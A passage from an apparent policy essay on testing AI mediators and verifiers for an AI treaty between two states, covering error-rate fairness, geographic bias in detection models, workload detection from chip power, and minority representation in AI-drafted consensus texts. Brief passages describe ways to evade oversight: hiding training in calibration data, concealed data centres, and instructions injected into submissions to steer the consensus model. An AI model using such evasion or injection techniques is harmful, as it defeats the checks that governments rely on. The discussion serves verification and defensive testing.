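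3. **Count cases as well as averaging them.** If the broker sides with the asker in 12 of 60 disputes and against the asker in another 12 because of who is asking, the average effect may be zero. The identity of the asker has still decided 24 rulings, or 40% of them.

4. **Remove the names and put other cues back one at a time.** The broker might recognise a delegation from its login, letterhead, time zone, date format or spelling, from its name for a disputed region, or from stored notes on an earlier session. The language of the prompt is another cue, as the tests on Chinese and French showed. So is the tone, and testers should include an angry delegation and a deferential one. Any cue that brings the bias back belongs on the list of things to hide from the broker.

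5. **Argue at length.** An AI delegate can play each government's negotiators, pressing the same case for at least five turns before the broker gives its view. The testers then check the answer for omitted facts and for retreats into vagueness, as well as for the verdict.

6. **Look at what the session leaves behind.** After the private sessions, the broker writes a joint draft. The testers vary who spoke last and how many sessions each side had, and see whether the draft moves.

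In the last step, the extra sessions should contain more argument but no new facts. A mediator ought to change its draft when a government reveals in private that it can accept 450 megawatts, and a test that penalised this would reward a broker for ignoring relevant information. If the threshold still moves towards the position of the government that talked more, the broker is responding to persistence.

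## Checking a verifier's error rates state by state

A verifier can treat two states unequally without talking to either. It reads power logs, satellite pictures and chip inventories, and flags the records that look like violations. Each record either shows a violation or doesn't, so testers who know the right answers can count the verifier's mistakes about each state. But those counts yield several error rates, and a verifier can treat both states equally by one rate and very unequally by another.

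### Three rates from one table

Suppose the verifier examines 10,000 records from each state, where each record is one day's power readings from one building. A has 500 violations among its records and B has 50. In both states the verifier catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of compliant records.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Violations missed | 50 | 5 |
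| Compliant records wrongly flagged | 190 | 199 |
| Compliant records passed | 9,310 | 9,751 |
| All flags | 640 | 244 |

The false alarm rate, the share of compliant records wrongly flagged, is 2% for both A (190/9,500) and B (199/9,950). The miss rate, the share of violations not flagged, is 10% for both. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 70% for A (450/640) but only 18% for B (45/244).

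So B has by far the better record, yet more than four in five of the flags against it are false. The flag totals are also misleading, because B has a tenth as many violations as A but more than a third as many flags. A newspaper in A would probably report the flag totals.

Anyone who knows the verifier's error rates can correct the totals. If *v* is the number of violations, the expected number of flags is 0.9*v* + 0.02(10,000 − *v*), and solving this for 640 and 244 flags gives 500 and 50 violations. The correction for B is fragile, because if B's false alarm rate were 2.44% rather than 2%, we would expect 244 flags even with no violations.

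### Why the rates cannot all be equal

The same conflict caused a public argument in the United States about COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, it rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which developed the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that this equal reliability led to the difference ProPublica found, because 51% of the black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white ones.

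The proof is one equation. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of records that are violations. Then

false alarm rate = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × (1 − miss rate).

The first term is 1/19 for A and 1/199 for B. If precision and the miss rate are the same in both states, A's false alarm rate must be more than ten times B's. Under that condition, the two false alarm rates can be equal only if the base rates are equal, the verifier never raises a false alarm, or it catches nothing.

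Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give each case a probability instead of a yes or no. The first of their three conditions is calibration, which means that in each state separately, 70% of the records scored 0.7 are violations, and likewise for every other score. The second is that compliant records get the same average score in both states, and the third is that violations do too. All three can hold only if the system predicts perfectly or violations are equally common in both states.

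To see why, let *x* be the average score of compliant records and *y* the average score of violations. Calibration makes a state's average score equal its base rate *p*, so *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*. This rearranges to *x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 1/19 for A and 1/199 for B. The same *x* and *y* can't satisfy both equations unless *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which is perfect prediction. The theorem applies to any method of scoring, so a panel of human inspectors would face the same limit.

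A and B can't solve this problem by changing the threshold, the score above which the verifier flags a record, because that only trades one kind of mistake for the other and leaves the base rates unchanged. Suppose the scores of compliant records and of violations follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. For 70% of flags on B to be correct, the verifier has to raise B's threshold until the false alarm rate falls to about 0.13%, which raises the miss rate from 10% to 37%. It could instead lower A's threshold until flags on A are as unreliable as flags on B, but that would produce about 2,200 false accusations against A.

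Better evidence helps more. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the three conditions can nearly hold when prediction is nearly perfect. Suppose every flag goes through a second check that is as accurate as the first and whose errors are unrelated. About 405 true flags and 4 false ones remain in A, and about 41 and 4 in B. Precision rises to 99% for A and 91% for B, so the gap shrinks from 52 points to 8, although the share of violations caught falls to 81%. Unrelated errors are hard to achieve, though. An odd cooling system that causes an error in the first check may well cause the same error in a second one that uses the same power data, so a site visit would be a better second check.

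### Which state gains from each choice

Equal false alarm rates favour a state whose violations are harder to detect. Suppose the verifier has a 2% false alarm rate for both states, but misses 40% of B's violations and only 10% of A's because B hides them better. Honest operators in both states then face the same risk of a false alarm, but a violation by B is four times as likely to go undetected.

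Equal miss rates favour the state that is easier to observe. On the same bell-curve assumption, catching 90% of B's violations would raise the false alarm rate for B to about 15%, or some 1,500 false accusations. That may seem fair if B is hiding things on purpose, but much less so if B just has more cloud cover.

Equal precision favours the state with fewer violations, because the verifier flags that state only on stronger evidence. B would like this. A could fairly complain that the verifier misses 37% of B's violations, though that is only about 18 violations, compared with 50 of A's. The rule also means flagging A on weaker evidence than B because of A's record, which is hard to defend to an innocent operator in A.

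Separate thresholds can also follow from one rule about how to weigh errors. If the treaty counts a miss as five times as bad as a false alarm, the verifier should flag any record with more than a one-in-six chance of being a violation. In the example, this barely changes A's rates, but B's false alarm rate falls to about 0.3%, its miss rate rises to 29%, and its precision rises to 56%. The state that worries more about being cheated will want to give misses more weight than the state that worries more about being accused will. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, expect a similar split between a regulator, who would accept more false alarms to catch every training run, and a company that rents out chips and doesn't want to flag legitimate customers. Each government is in both positions, because it polices its rival and answers for its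 own companies.

Equal precision and the cost rule share a weakness because both need each state's base rate of violations. A state that hides its violations well will seem to have a low base rate, so it will get a higher threshold, which makes hiding them even easier. Inspecting a random sample of unflagged records would limit this.

I would prefer false alarm and miss rates to be as similar as possible across the states, with the estimated precision printed on every flag. A minister in A who reads "about 18% of such flags are correct" is less likely to treat the flag as proof. The treaty should also impose no penalty for a flag until someone has investigated it.

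### Regional gaps in imagery

In the central example, the verifier is equally accurate for both states, but real systems seldom are. One state may have supplied fewer labelled examples, or have different buildings or chips, more cloud cover, or better hiding places.

Most of the research on images predates 2025 and concerns household objects, land use and poverty, so it is only indirect evidence about spotting data centres. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested nearly 100 vision models on photographs of household objects from around the world. As models improved on the standard benchmark, their accuracy on one set of photographs rose almost twice as fast for Europe as for Africa, and the gap between the two more than tripled from the weakest models to the best. Part of that increase is arithmetic,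 because a model that recognises almost nothing in either region cannot have a large gap between them. On a second set of photographs, the gap did not reliably grow or shrink as models improved.

More representative data worked much better. When Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of one model on the first set, the gap on that set fell from 17.1 points to 5.5. The gap on the second set, which the model had not trained on, fell from 4.9 points to 1.6.

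Testing a model only in places it was trained on can hide gaps in its accuracy elsewhere. In *Segmenting across places*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) trained models to label land in satellite pictures of Chinese districts as forest, road, building and other types. Labelling such pictures by hand is expensive, so developers often train a model on a few places and use it elsewhere. On new pictures from districts it had already seen, one model scored 0.63 for rural areas and 0.60 for urban ones, where 1 is a perfect match. When it was trained on eight districts and tested on four others, it scored 0.36 for rural areas and 0.49 for urban ones. Rural districts differed more from one another, so what the model learned in one was less useful in another. One method of adapting the model to the new districts raised both scores but widened the gap from 0.12 to 0.15, and another narrowed it very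 slightly.

In *Mitigating Urban-Rural Disparities in Contrastive Representation Learning with Satellite Imagery*, Zhang and Chunara (2024) report that their model recognised straight, paved roads but missed curved, sandy ones. Similar urban-rural gaps appeared when they used Segment Anything, a general-purpose model trained on 11 million images, though their own training method reduced them. For one of their two datasets, they also discarded images with more than 10% cloud. This is normal in research, but a verifier that did it would have far fewer images of a cloudy state than of a dry one, and its published accuracy would not reflect that.

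A model may also rely on a shortcut that works better in one state than in the other. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, found that satellite estimates of wealth in ten countries were good at ranking places nationally, but noticeably worse at ranking cities against cities, villages against villages, or both. Much of the estimates' apparent accuracy probably came from distinguishing urban from rural places. A data-centre detector might similarly learn to look for large rooftop cooling units, and then miss sites in a state that cools its chips with river water.

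Errors can also run in opposite directions and cancel out in an average. Kondmann and Zhu (2021), in *Under the Radar*, estimated poverty in Indian villages from their lights at night. They compared villages that had many members of a disadvantaged group with villages that had few but were otherwise similar in location, size, poverty and electrification. The estimates overstated poverty by about one percentage point for the scheduled tribes and understated it by 0.3 to 0.4 points for the scheduled castes. Testers of a verifier could match sites in the same way, pairing those in A and B that have the same size, climate and use, so that a difference in error rates can't simply reflect a difference in what the two states have built.

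Newer results are mixed, so A and B can't assume that a newer model is free of geographic bias. *GeoBS* (2025) found much less of this bias in large general-purpose models for satellite images than in models built for one task. But of the two it compared, the one that was almost always more accurate was also much more biased. *GeoBiaset* (2026) cites a benchmark on which models that guess where a picture was taken showed gaps of up to 42% between the best and worst regions. *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) tested language models on reconstructing journeys and found differences of up to 50% between regions, which it attributes to training data concentrated on the Western world.

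There may also be little data to train a verifier on. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) quotes an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and notes that this is probably too low because it omits Chinese facilities. A verifier trained on such a list would be worse at recognising an ordinary Chinese data centre. Satellites are also unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and may confuse data centres with other industrial buildings. The state with more such buildings would get more false alarms.

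### Documents in two languages

There is less evidence on documents. Bladon and Bent's translation test measured which country a model blamed, not whether it noticed a false entry in a log.

In a direct test, testers would plant the same discrepancy in equivalent files, such as 40 megawatts that appear in a substation's records but not in the data centre's own. Half the files would be in A's language and half in B's, each in that country's usual format, and the testers would compare the verifier's miss rates on the two halves. They should also include compliant files with innocent oddities, such as a meter reading entered a day late, because a verifier that processes one language poorly might flag whatever it fails to interpret.

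### Unfamiliar chips and unfamiliar work

More direct evidence comes from attempts to tell what a chip is doing from its physical behaviour. Many proposed treaties would restrict training large models but allow running finished ones (inference), so a verifier has to tell the two apart.

Rahman and Tajdari did this using nine readings that chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. Across nine models of Nvidia chip, their classifier was 98.2% accurate. When they trained it on eight models and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99% accurate every time. When they trained it on a single consumer chip and tested it on data-centre chips, accuracy often fell below 50%. Variety in the training data evidently matters a great deal. All nine models were Nvidia's, however, so the result is little evidence of how well the classifier would work on chips a state designs itself.

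Their classifier also shows how much precision depends on the base rate. It caught 98.9% of the material that was training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the material that wasn't, with a precision of 97.4%. But 62% of the runs in the study were training. If only one record in 200 were a violation, as in B, the same error rates would give a precision of about 14%. A company could truthfully advertise the 97% precision measured in the study, even though about 86% of the verifier's accusations against B would be wrong.

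Even on one type of chip, an unfamiliar kind of work can cause serious errors. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe to the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy. They caution that nobody has yet shown that this works on other hardware. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the two published versions of their classifier on new recordings from an H200, made with a somewhat different measuring set-up. The version hardened against cheating detected hidden training but also flagged every sample of a permitted task, the stage at which a model reads a user's prompt. The other version flagged only 2.4% of those samples but missed one form of hidden training entirely. If B's data centres spend more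 time reading long prompts than A's do, the hardened version would wrongly flag B far more often.

Kimpson proposes recording each operator's declared work on its own chips and flagging whatever doesn't match. The method caught at least 99.9% of hidden-training samples and wrongly flagged 0.6% of ordinary text generation. It suits two unlike states because each state's normal work becomes its own standard. But its accuracy depends on the recording. When the recording covered only a few minutes of a single day's work, the method flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days. And an operator who slipped 18 samples of training into a calibration set of 340 could hide one kind of training without setting off an alarm. The experiment used one chip and one small model, while a state with many kinds of AI work would have far more to declare and more chances to leave something out. An alarm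 means only that the work was undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but doesn't establish a breach.

Measuring a whole building's power is less intrusive, but it has its own sources of false alarms. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for the roughly once-a-second rhythm of large training runs. In simulations, they caught at least 96% of undisguised runs at a 1% false alarm rate. Some permitted inference has a similar rhythm. The power controls of some chips do too, so a compliant operator using those chips could set off repeated alarms. Kimpson et al. recommend calibrating on data recorded at each facility while no training is running, and someone would have to certify that none was.

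That 1% false alarm rate applies to each five-minute window, and a day has 288 of them, so an innocent facility would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combine a day's windows into one decision, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. A state with 100 facilities would get about 290 false alarms a day if each window were judged separately, and about one every ten days with the combined decision. A treaty that specifies only "1%" would leave unclear whether the rate applies to each window or each day.

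### Places to hide

Geography gives some states more ways to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists satellite images, inspections and suppliers' records as ways to find secret data centres, but says these methods would have difficulty with sites that are underwater or otherwise hidden and have strong security. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), an underwater site with the power of 100,000 advanced chips is feasible, but only under demanding conditions. Satellites could probably track its construction, but finding it afterwards would be much harder. An underground site is easier to maintain and may be easier to detect once built, but its builders could disguise the digging as mining.

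A state with a long coast or many mines therefore probably has a higher true miss rate than a flat, landlocked one, even if the verifier performs equally well on every site it can see. Testers can't measure this difference from known sites, so they would have to estimate it, perhaps by having a team try to plan a hidden site in each country. A and B would dispute the estimates.

### How many errors are tolerable

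In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. Each visit was also an opportunity to spy. The two sides had other disagreements too and never agreed on a full ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive checks.

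In the two-state table, B has 244 flagged records. If inspectors may visit three of them, chosen at random, they have a 54% chance of finding no violation. With seven visits, the chance is 24%. In A, three visits would have only a 3% chance of finding no violation. A statistician can calculate these chances, but A's government has to judge whether a 24% chance of finding no violation in B is good enough.

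Technical facts still limit what anyone can reasonably claim. Daley explains that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity does muffle its seismic signal. Opponents of the test ban chose the assumptions under which this looked easiest, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be to do in secret. Daley expects the same kind of argument over how large an undeclared AI training run the verifier must detect, with what probability, and how soon. The advantage goes to whoever can present every imaginable evasion as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable. If a treaty openly allows for a 10% miss rate, its supporters can reply that both governments agreed to expect some missed violations.

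## Checking that a minority is heard in group talks

Suppose five smaller states join A and B's treaty, and the broker has to draft a clause on surprise inspections. Five of the seven governments want the inspections. The other two object because inspectors would have to cross military bases to reach their data centres. A draft that ignored this objection could still treat A and B identically, so swapping those two names would not reveal the problem.

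Most of the evidence on how AI treats minorities in a group comes from experiments with citizens. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine with thousands of UK residents.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a common text

1. Each member of a small group, usually five people, privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average opinion was 65 words long.
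2. A language model drafts 16 candidate group statements from these opinions. Its developers trained it on statements that earlier participants had rated highly.
3. A second, smaller model reads each member's opinion and predicts how that member would rank the 16 candidates.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats this simulated election to produce several statements.
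5. The members rank those statements themselves, and the same rule picks one.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winning statement. The machine drafts new statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and the members vote again.
7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The Schulze method starts by comparing drafts in pairs. Suppose three of the seven states rank three drafts in the order X, Y, Z, two rank them Y, Z, X, and two rank them Z, X, Y. X beats Y by 5 votes to 2, Y beats Z by 5 to 2, and Z beats X by 4 to 3, which forms a cycle. The method then compares chains of wins, rating each chain by the smallest winning vote in it. The chain from X to Z through Y has 5 votes at each step, while every chain leading back to X includes Z's 4-vote win, so X wins. Near-copies of a draft don't split its vote, which matters when one model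 has written all 16 candidates.

### What the minority gained

The experiments involved 5,734 people. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six. They trained one member of each group to mediate and promised that person a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, and neither their statements nor the machine's went through a round of critiques.

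A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than people's, and better at capturing the majority's perspective. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The machine therefore seems to outperform people mostly at pleasing the group as a whole.

Discussion through the machine also brought people's views closer together. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read one another's opinions did not converge. The initial majority grew more often (in 29% to 32% of rounds) than the minority did (in 20% to 26%).

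To measure the minority's influence on the text, Tessler and colleagues used a program that turns any passage into a list of 768 numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. They did this for every opinion and group statement, and for two plain sentences that agreed and disagreed with the proposal in question. The line between those two sentences became a scale, and each opinion and statement got a position on it. They then modelled a statement's position as

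*s* = *wm* + (1 − *w*)*M*,

where *m* is the minority's average position, *M* is the majority's, and *w* is the minority's weight. Suppose the majority is at +1 and the minority at −1. A statement at +0.42 gives the minority a weight of 0.29, and one at +0.28 gives it 0.36.

The researchers estimated those two weights across many groups. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. They had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised ones. The likely reason is that the first statement appealed to the majority, the minority criticised it, and the revision moved towards the minority. For A and B, this is a good reason to include a round of critiques.

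However, the scale is crude. Positions on it accounted for only 41% of the variation in how strongly participants said they agreed or disagreed, and it records only which way a text leans. A clause such as "most parties favour inspections, with some reservations" could sit at the right point on the scale without mentioning military bases, the two objectors' only concern. An average weight of 0.36 could also include groups in which the minority had no influence.

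### The voting rule can decide the outcome

Suppose five members rate two drafts out of 10.

| Draft | Ratings | Total | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9, 9, 9, 2, 2 | 31 | 2 |
| Second | 6, 6, 6, 6, 5 | 29 | 5 |

The first draft has the higher total rating and wins a majority vote by 3 to 2. The second wins under a rule that prioritizes the worst-off member. It also wins under Nash's rule if failed talks are worth zero to everyone, because the product of its ratings is 6,480, compared with 2,916 for the first. The members' opinions are the same in each case, so a broker could defend either draft as the will of the group.

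With only two candidates, the Schulze method is a majority vote, so the Habermas Machine would choose the first draft. Its voting rule therefore doesn't guarantee the minority the weight that the researchers measured. That weight may have come from the range of candidates, from the critiques, or from majorities that didn't much mind a compromise. Five governments that objected to compromise might have produced a very different figure.

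In a follow-up paper, Tessler and colleagues point out that designers can change the rule, and that an earlier version of the system tried several, from a plain sum to one that counted only the most dissenting member. They prefer rankings because ratings have to be compared between people, which is as doubtful here as it was for utilities, and because people can gain by exaggerating their ratings. However, rankings don't show how strongly people prefer a draft, so a majority that barely prefers the first draft counts as much as one that strongly prefers it.

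A minority can also lose before the vote. If none of the 16 candidates resembles the second draft, even the most protective rule has to choose something like the first. The Habermas Machine prevented exact duplicates but did nothing else to make its candidates diverse. The minority can also lose if the model wrongly predicts that the two dissenters would give the first draft a 7, because that draft's lowest predicted rating becomes 7 and it wins under the protective rule as well. The follow-up paper warns that such errors may be more common for people who write in non-standard English or another language. Testers can check for these errors by comparing each state's predicted rankings with its actual rankings.

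### Summaries of hundreds of opinions

The results look worse when language models summarise large sets of opinions without a simulated vote. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. For the minority test, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about American tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. A model trained on human ratings scored how well each summary captured each opinion, from 0 to 1.

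Every model's summaries captured the self-described minority's opinions less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. People can be wrong about how unusual they are, so the researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content. The two groups overlapped by less than 10%, but the summaries captured the second group's opinions less well too. Across all ten topics in the wider study, the average gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 for opinions chosen at random. The 0.036 gap is half the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models.

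The scoring model might explain some of this gap. Its scores correlated only moderately with human ratings, at about 0.5. It may also be worse at recognising an unusual opinion when a summary paraphrases it, and the random comparison can't rule that out.

This result is also compatible with the Habermas Machine's. On the scale used above, a statement that gives a 29% minority exactly proportional weight scores +0.42, which is 0.58 from the majority and 1.42 from the minority. It therefore still represents the minority's view much less well. A and B would have to decide whether "heard" means having proportional influence on the text or recognising one's own position in it. The two objecting states would probably insist on being able to recognise their position.

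The order in which parties speak may also matter. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise debates in the European Parliament. The summaries systematically left out speeches from the middle of a debate, represented non-English speakers less faithfully and represented left-of-centre parties better. Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers made no difference. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* also lists order bias as a finding, but its detailed check of two models found no consistent effect. Order may matter less for short, anonymous comments than for long speeches that the summary has to attribute to named speakers. Treaty filings are more like the speeches, so testers should shuffle the order of the seven states' submissions and see whether the draft changes.

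Cunningham and colleagues also warn that a summary can score well on standard measures even when it reverses a speaker's position. A draft report that listed the two objectors as supporting inspections would share most of its words and themes with an accurate one. Their method reconstructs each speaker's position from the summary and compares it with the original speech.

Protecting a broker from manipulation could make it harder for a minority to be heard. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies participants who slip instructions for the model into their submissions to amplify one view or suppress another. One defence it tests is retraining the model that writes the consensus, with instructions to respect the majority. Such training might stop one state from hijacking a draft, but it might also teach the model to discount one state's sincere objection,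 so anyone using it should measure both effects.

### A guarantee of proportional representation

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that gives minorities a mathematical guarantee. The method produces a slate of statements instead of a single text. A language model writes candidate statements and predicts how much each person would agree with them, and a voting procedure chooses among them.

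Let *n* be the number of people and *k* the number of statements in the slate. The method matches each person to one statement, with about *n*/*k* people per statement. The slate fails if, for some level θ, a group of at least *n*/*k* people would all rate a missing statement at θ or higher but all rate their own matched statements below θ. So a slate can't pass if it leaves out a statement that a large enough group agrees on and matches every member of that group to a statement they like less.

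To build such a slate, the method searches for a statement and a group of the required size such that the lowest rating anyone in the group would give the statement is as high as possible. It assigns the group to that statement and repeats the search with the remaining people. The exact guarantee holds only if the language model finds the best statement and predicts the ratings correctly.

With five people and three statements, *n*/*k* is 1.67, so two people are enough. If both dissenters would give a missing statement an 8, at least one of them must already have a statement they rate 8 or higher.

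A treaty, however, has only one text, so *k* is 1 and the required group is everyone. The guarantee therefore does not protect two dissenters, and the draft rated 9, 9, 9, 2, 2 would pass. The method is more useful earlier, for listing the positions that the broker has to address before it drafts anything. With seven states and four statements, two states that agree can claim a place on that list. A single objector could be sure of a place only if the list had seven statements, in which case each state could simply write its own.

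### Approval without deliberation

Some critics think that seeking the widest approval is the wrong aim. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, distinguish adding up preferences from deliberation, in which people reflect, justify their views to one another and sometimes change them. They support using AI to help people deliberate. Participants in the Habermas Machine sometimes changed their minds, reporting in 30% of rounds that they had moved closer to the group's opinion, but they never addressed one another or had to answer each other's arguments directly. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* similarly argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation.

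Other critics worry that a consensus can hide a conflict. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises several of their arguments. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to speak for themselves, and that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation. Palomo Hernández argues that the choices of training data, target and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue that such systems take the politics out of political disagreements. On each of these arguments, a participant's approval of the final text is not enough to show that the process was legitimate.

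In their follow-up paper, Tessler and colleagues address the same concerns without naming these critics. They define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a discussion, which may be less than what they believe. A good group statement can therefore record agreement on one point and disagreement on another. The machine's statements are also proposals that people can reject. Most participants felt they had influenced the result and almost never felt pushed towards a view. Tessler and colleagues concede that private mediation does little to build trust or empathy, and that seeking approval in very large groups could produce short, bland statements.

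This is a reasonable defence of what such a system could do, but a weaker defence of a system trained to win approval, because a sentence that hides a disagreement may well be more popular than one that states it. For example, all seven states might approve of inspections "with due regard for security". The five supporters would take this to mean that inspectors must wear badges, and the two objectors would take it to mean that inspectors must stay off the bases. The broker would record a consensus, but an arbiter would later have to settle the dispute.

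Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, describes a measure that can detect some of this. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank the policy options. For each pair of participants, one calculates how closely their ratings of the considerations match, how closely their rankings of the options match, and the gap between the two:

gap = |ρ(considerations) − ρ(options)|.

Here ρ is a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones. If two states rank the options almost identically (0.9) but have nearly unrelated views of the considerations (0.1), the gap is 0.8, and their agreement may break down in the first hard case. If two states disagree about both the options and the considerations, the gap is small, and they at least share an understanding of what divides them, which political scientists call meta-consensus.

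For a treaty, the broker could use a simpler check. Before anyone signs, it could give each government the same ten invented incidents and ask what the clause requires in each. If the five supporters and the two objectors give different answers, the wording conceals a dispute they have not resolved. Diplomats sometimes choose vague wording deliberately because it may be the only wording everyone will sign, but the governments should still know when they are doing so.

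### From five residents to seven states

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments spent about an hour on questions that the researchers had vetted, and their answers had no consequences. An online assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the UK population, came closest to testing entrenched positions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of its nine topics, but did not move on Brexit. An argument between governments about inspectors on military bases is probably more like Brexit than the other topics.

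States also hold vetoes. Suppose the ratings in the table belong to five states, and each would rate having no treaty at 3. Two of them rate the first draft at 2, so they would refuse to sign it, and only the second draft could get all five signatures. A veto protects a minority better than any voting rule, as long as the others need its signature. If the other three can go ahead on their own, the two must choose between joining a treaty they dislike and being left out. A veto can also let one state block a clause that everyone else needs.

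According to the follow-up paper, the Habermas Machine relies on participants giving sincere opinions. The rule that protects the worst-off member is especially easy to exploit by lying. If one of the three states that prefer the first draft falsely rates the second at 1 instead of 6, the second draft's lowest rating drops below the first's and the first draft wins, so the majority has used the minority's protection against it. This lie would not change the result of a majority vote between two drafts, but with three or more drafts a state can sometimes gain by misreporting its ranking too.

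"In proportion to numbers" is also ambiguous when the parties are states. One objector among seven would get a weight of 0.14 if each state counted equally. If states were weighted by population, its weight could be close to zero or more than half. A government also represents millions of people, some of whom agree with the other side. The broker can't learn this internal minority's views unless someone else submits them, and many governments would object if anyone did. Equal weight for each state is the usual diplomatic convention and probably the only one that small states would accept.

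Small states may also be afraid to object openly. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models in decisions, describes a system in which a group member with a minority view shares it privately with the AI, which presents it to the others as its own. This might suit a small state that depends on A for trade, but A could never be sure whether the broker was reporting an objection or inventing one, which is a problem for a system meant to be neutral. The broker could instead state that at least one party objects, without naming it. Neither approach guarantees that the others will listen. The review also cites an experiment in which an AI devil's advocate had little effect when it challenged a group's majority.

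Governments won't spend weeks on trial negotiations, so testers will be tempted to rehearse with AI delegates, but these rehearsals are likely to show too much agreement. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and replaced each person with an AI agent that started from that person's answer. In the comparison that covered nearly all the groups, the AI groups reached full consensus more often than the human ones by 34 or 44 percentage points, depending on the type of model. About a fifth of the people never posted anything, while the agents almost always did, but the gap was almost the same when Shao compared groups with matching participation. Flechtner reports that groups of AI agents discussing citizens' assembly topics started with about a third of the diversity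 of views found in human assemblies. A broker that brings seven AI delegates to agreement may therefore have had very little disagreement to overcome.

AI delegates are still useful for testing whether an objection changes the text. Zaghouani proposes deleting a contribution and having the system write the statement again. For the inspections clause, testers would generate 20 drafts without the two objectors' filings and 20 with them. If the two sets differ no more than drafts within each set do, the objection had no effect. If they differ more, someone has to read them, because an objection can also push a draft in the wrong direction. Testers can then run a swap test, giving the same objection to a different pair of states and to A and B themselves, to see whether its effect depends on who objects.

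## Correcting a bias once it is found

If testing shows that the arbiter rules against B more often than against A on mirrored cases, the two governments could stop using it or try to fix it. The easiest fix is to add a sentence to the prompt, and the most laborious is to train the arbiter further on principles that both governments have negotiated.

### Telling the model to be neutral

An instruction to be neutral takes almost no effort to add, and both governments can read it. In Bladon and Bent's test, such an instruction roughly halved Qwen's bias toward China, but the effect depended on the question. The odds of Qwen choosing China as the country that had acted more justifiably fell from about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1 (log-odds of 3.09 and 1.37). When asked which country had acted less justifiably, Qwen still chose the other country at odds of about 7 to 1, even with the instruction.

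Salnikov and colleagues had even less success when they asked models to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes. GPT-4o-mini chose the American view over the Chinese one 83% of the time, compared with 81% without the request. But when they told it to answer as a Chinese patriot, it chose the Chinese view 95% of the time, up from 19%. One plausible reason is that the patriot instruction specifies which side to favor, whereas a request to be unbiased requires the model to estimate how biased its usual answer is. The result also reveals a security risk, because anyone who can edit the broker's prompt can change whose side it takes.

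Anthropic puts rules about political balance in the standing instructions of its model Claude. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that such instructions can make a substantial difference but are not foolproof. They can also overcorrect, as when an instruction against sycophancy turned GPT-4.1 against the person asking. A and B should therefore treat a new instruction as a change to the broker and measure its effect.

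### Hiding who the parties are

Blinding replaces the states' names with labels such as "Party D" before the broker reads the file. The same idea reduced deference to the asker far more than instructions alone did.

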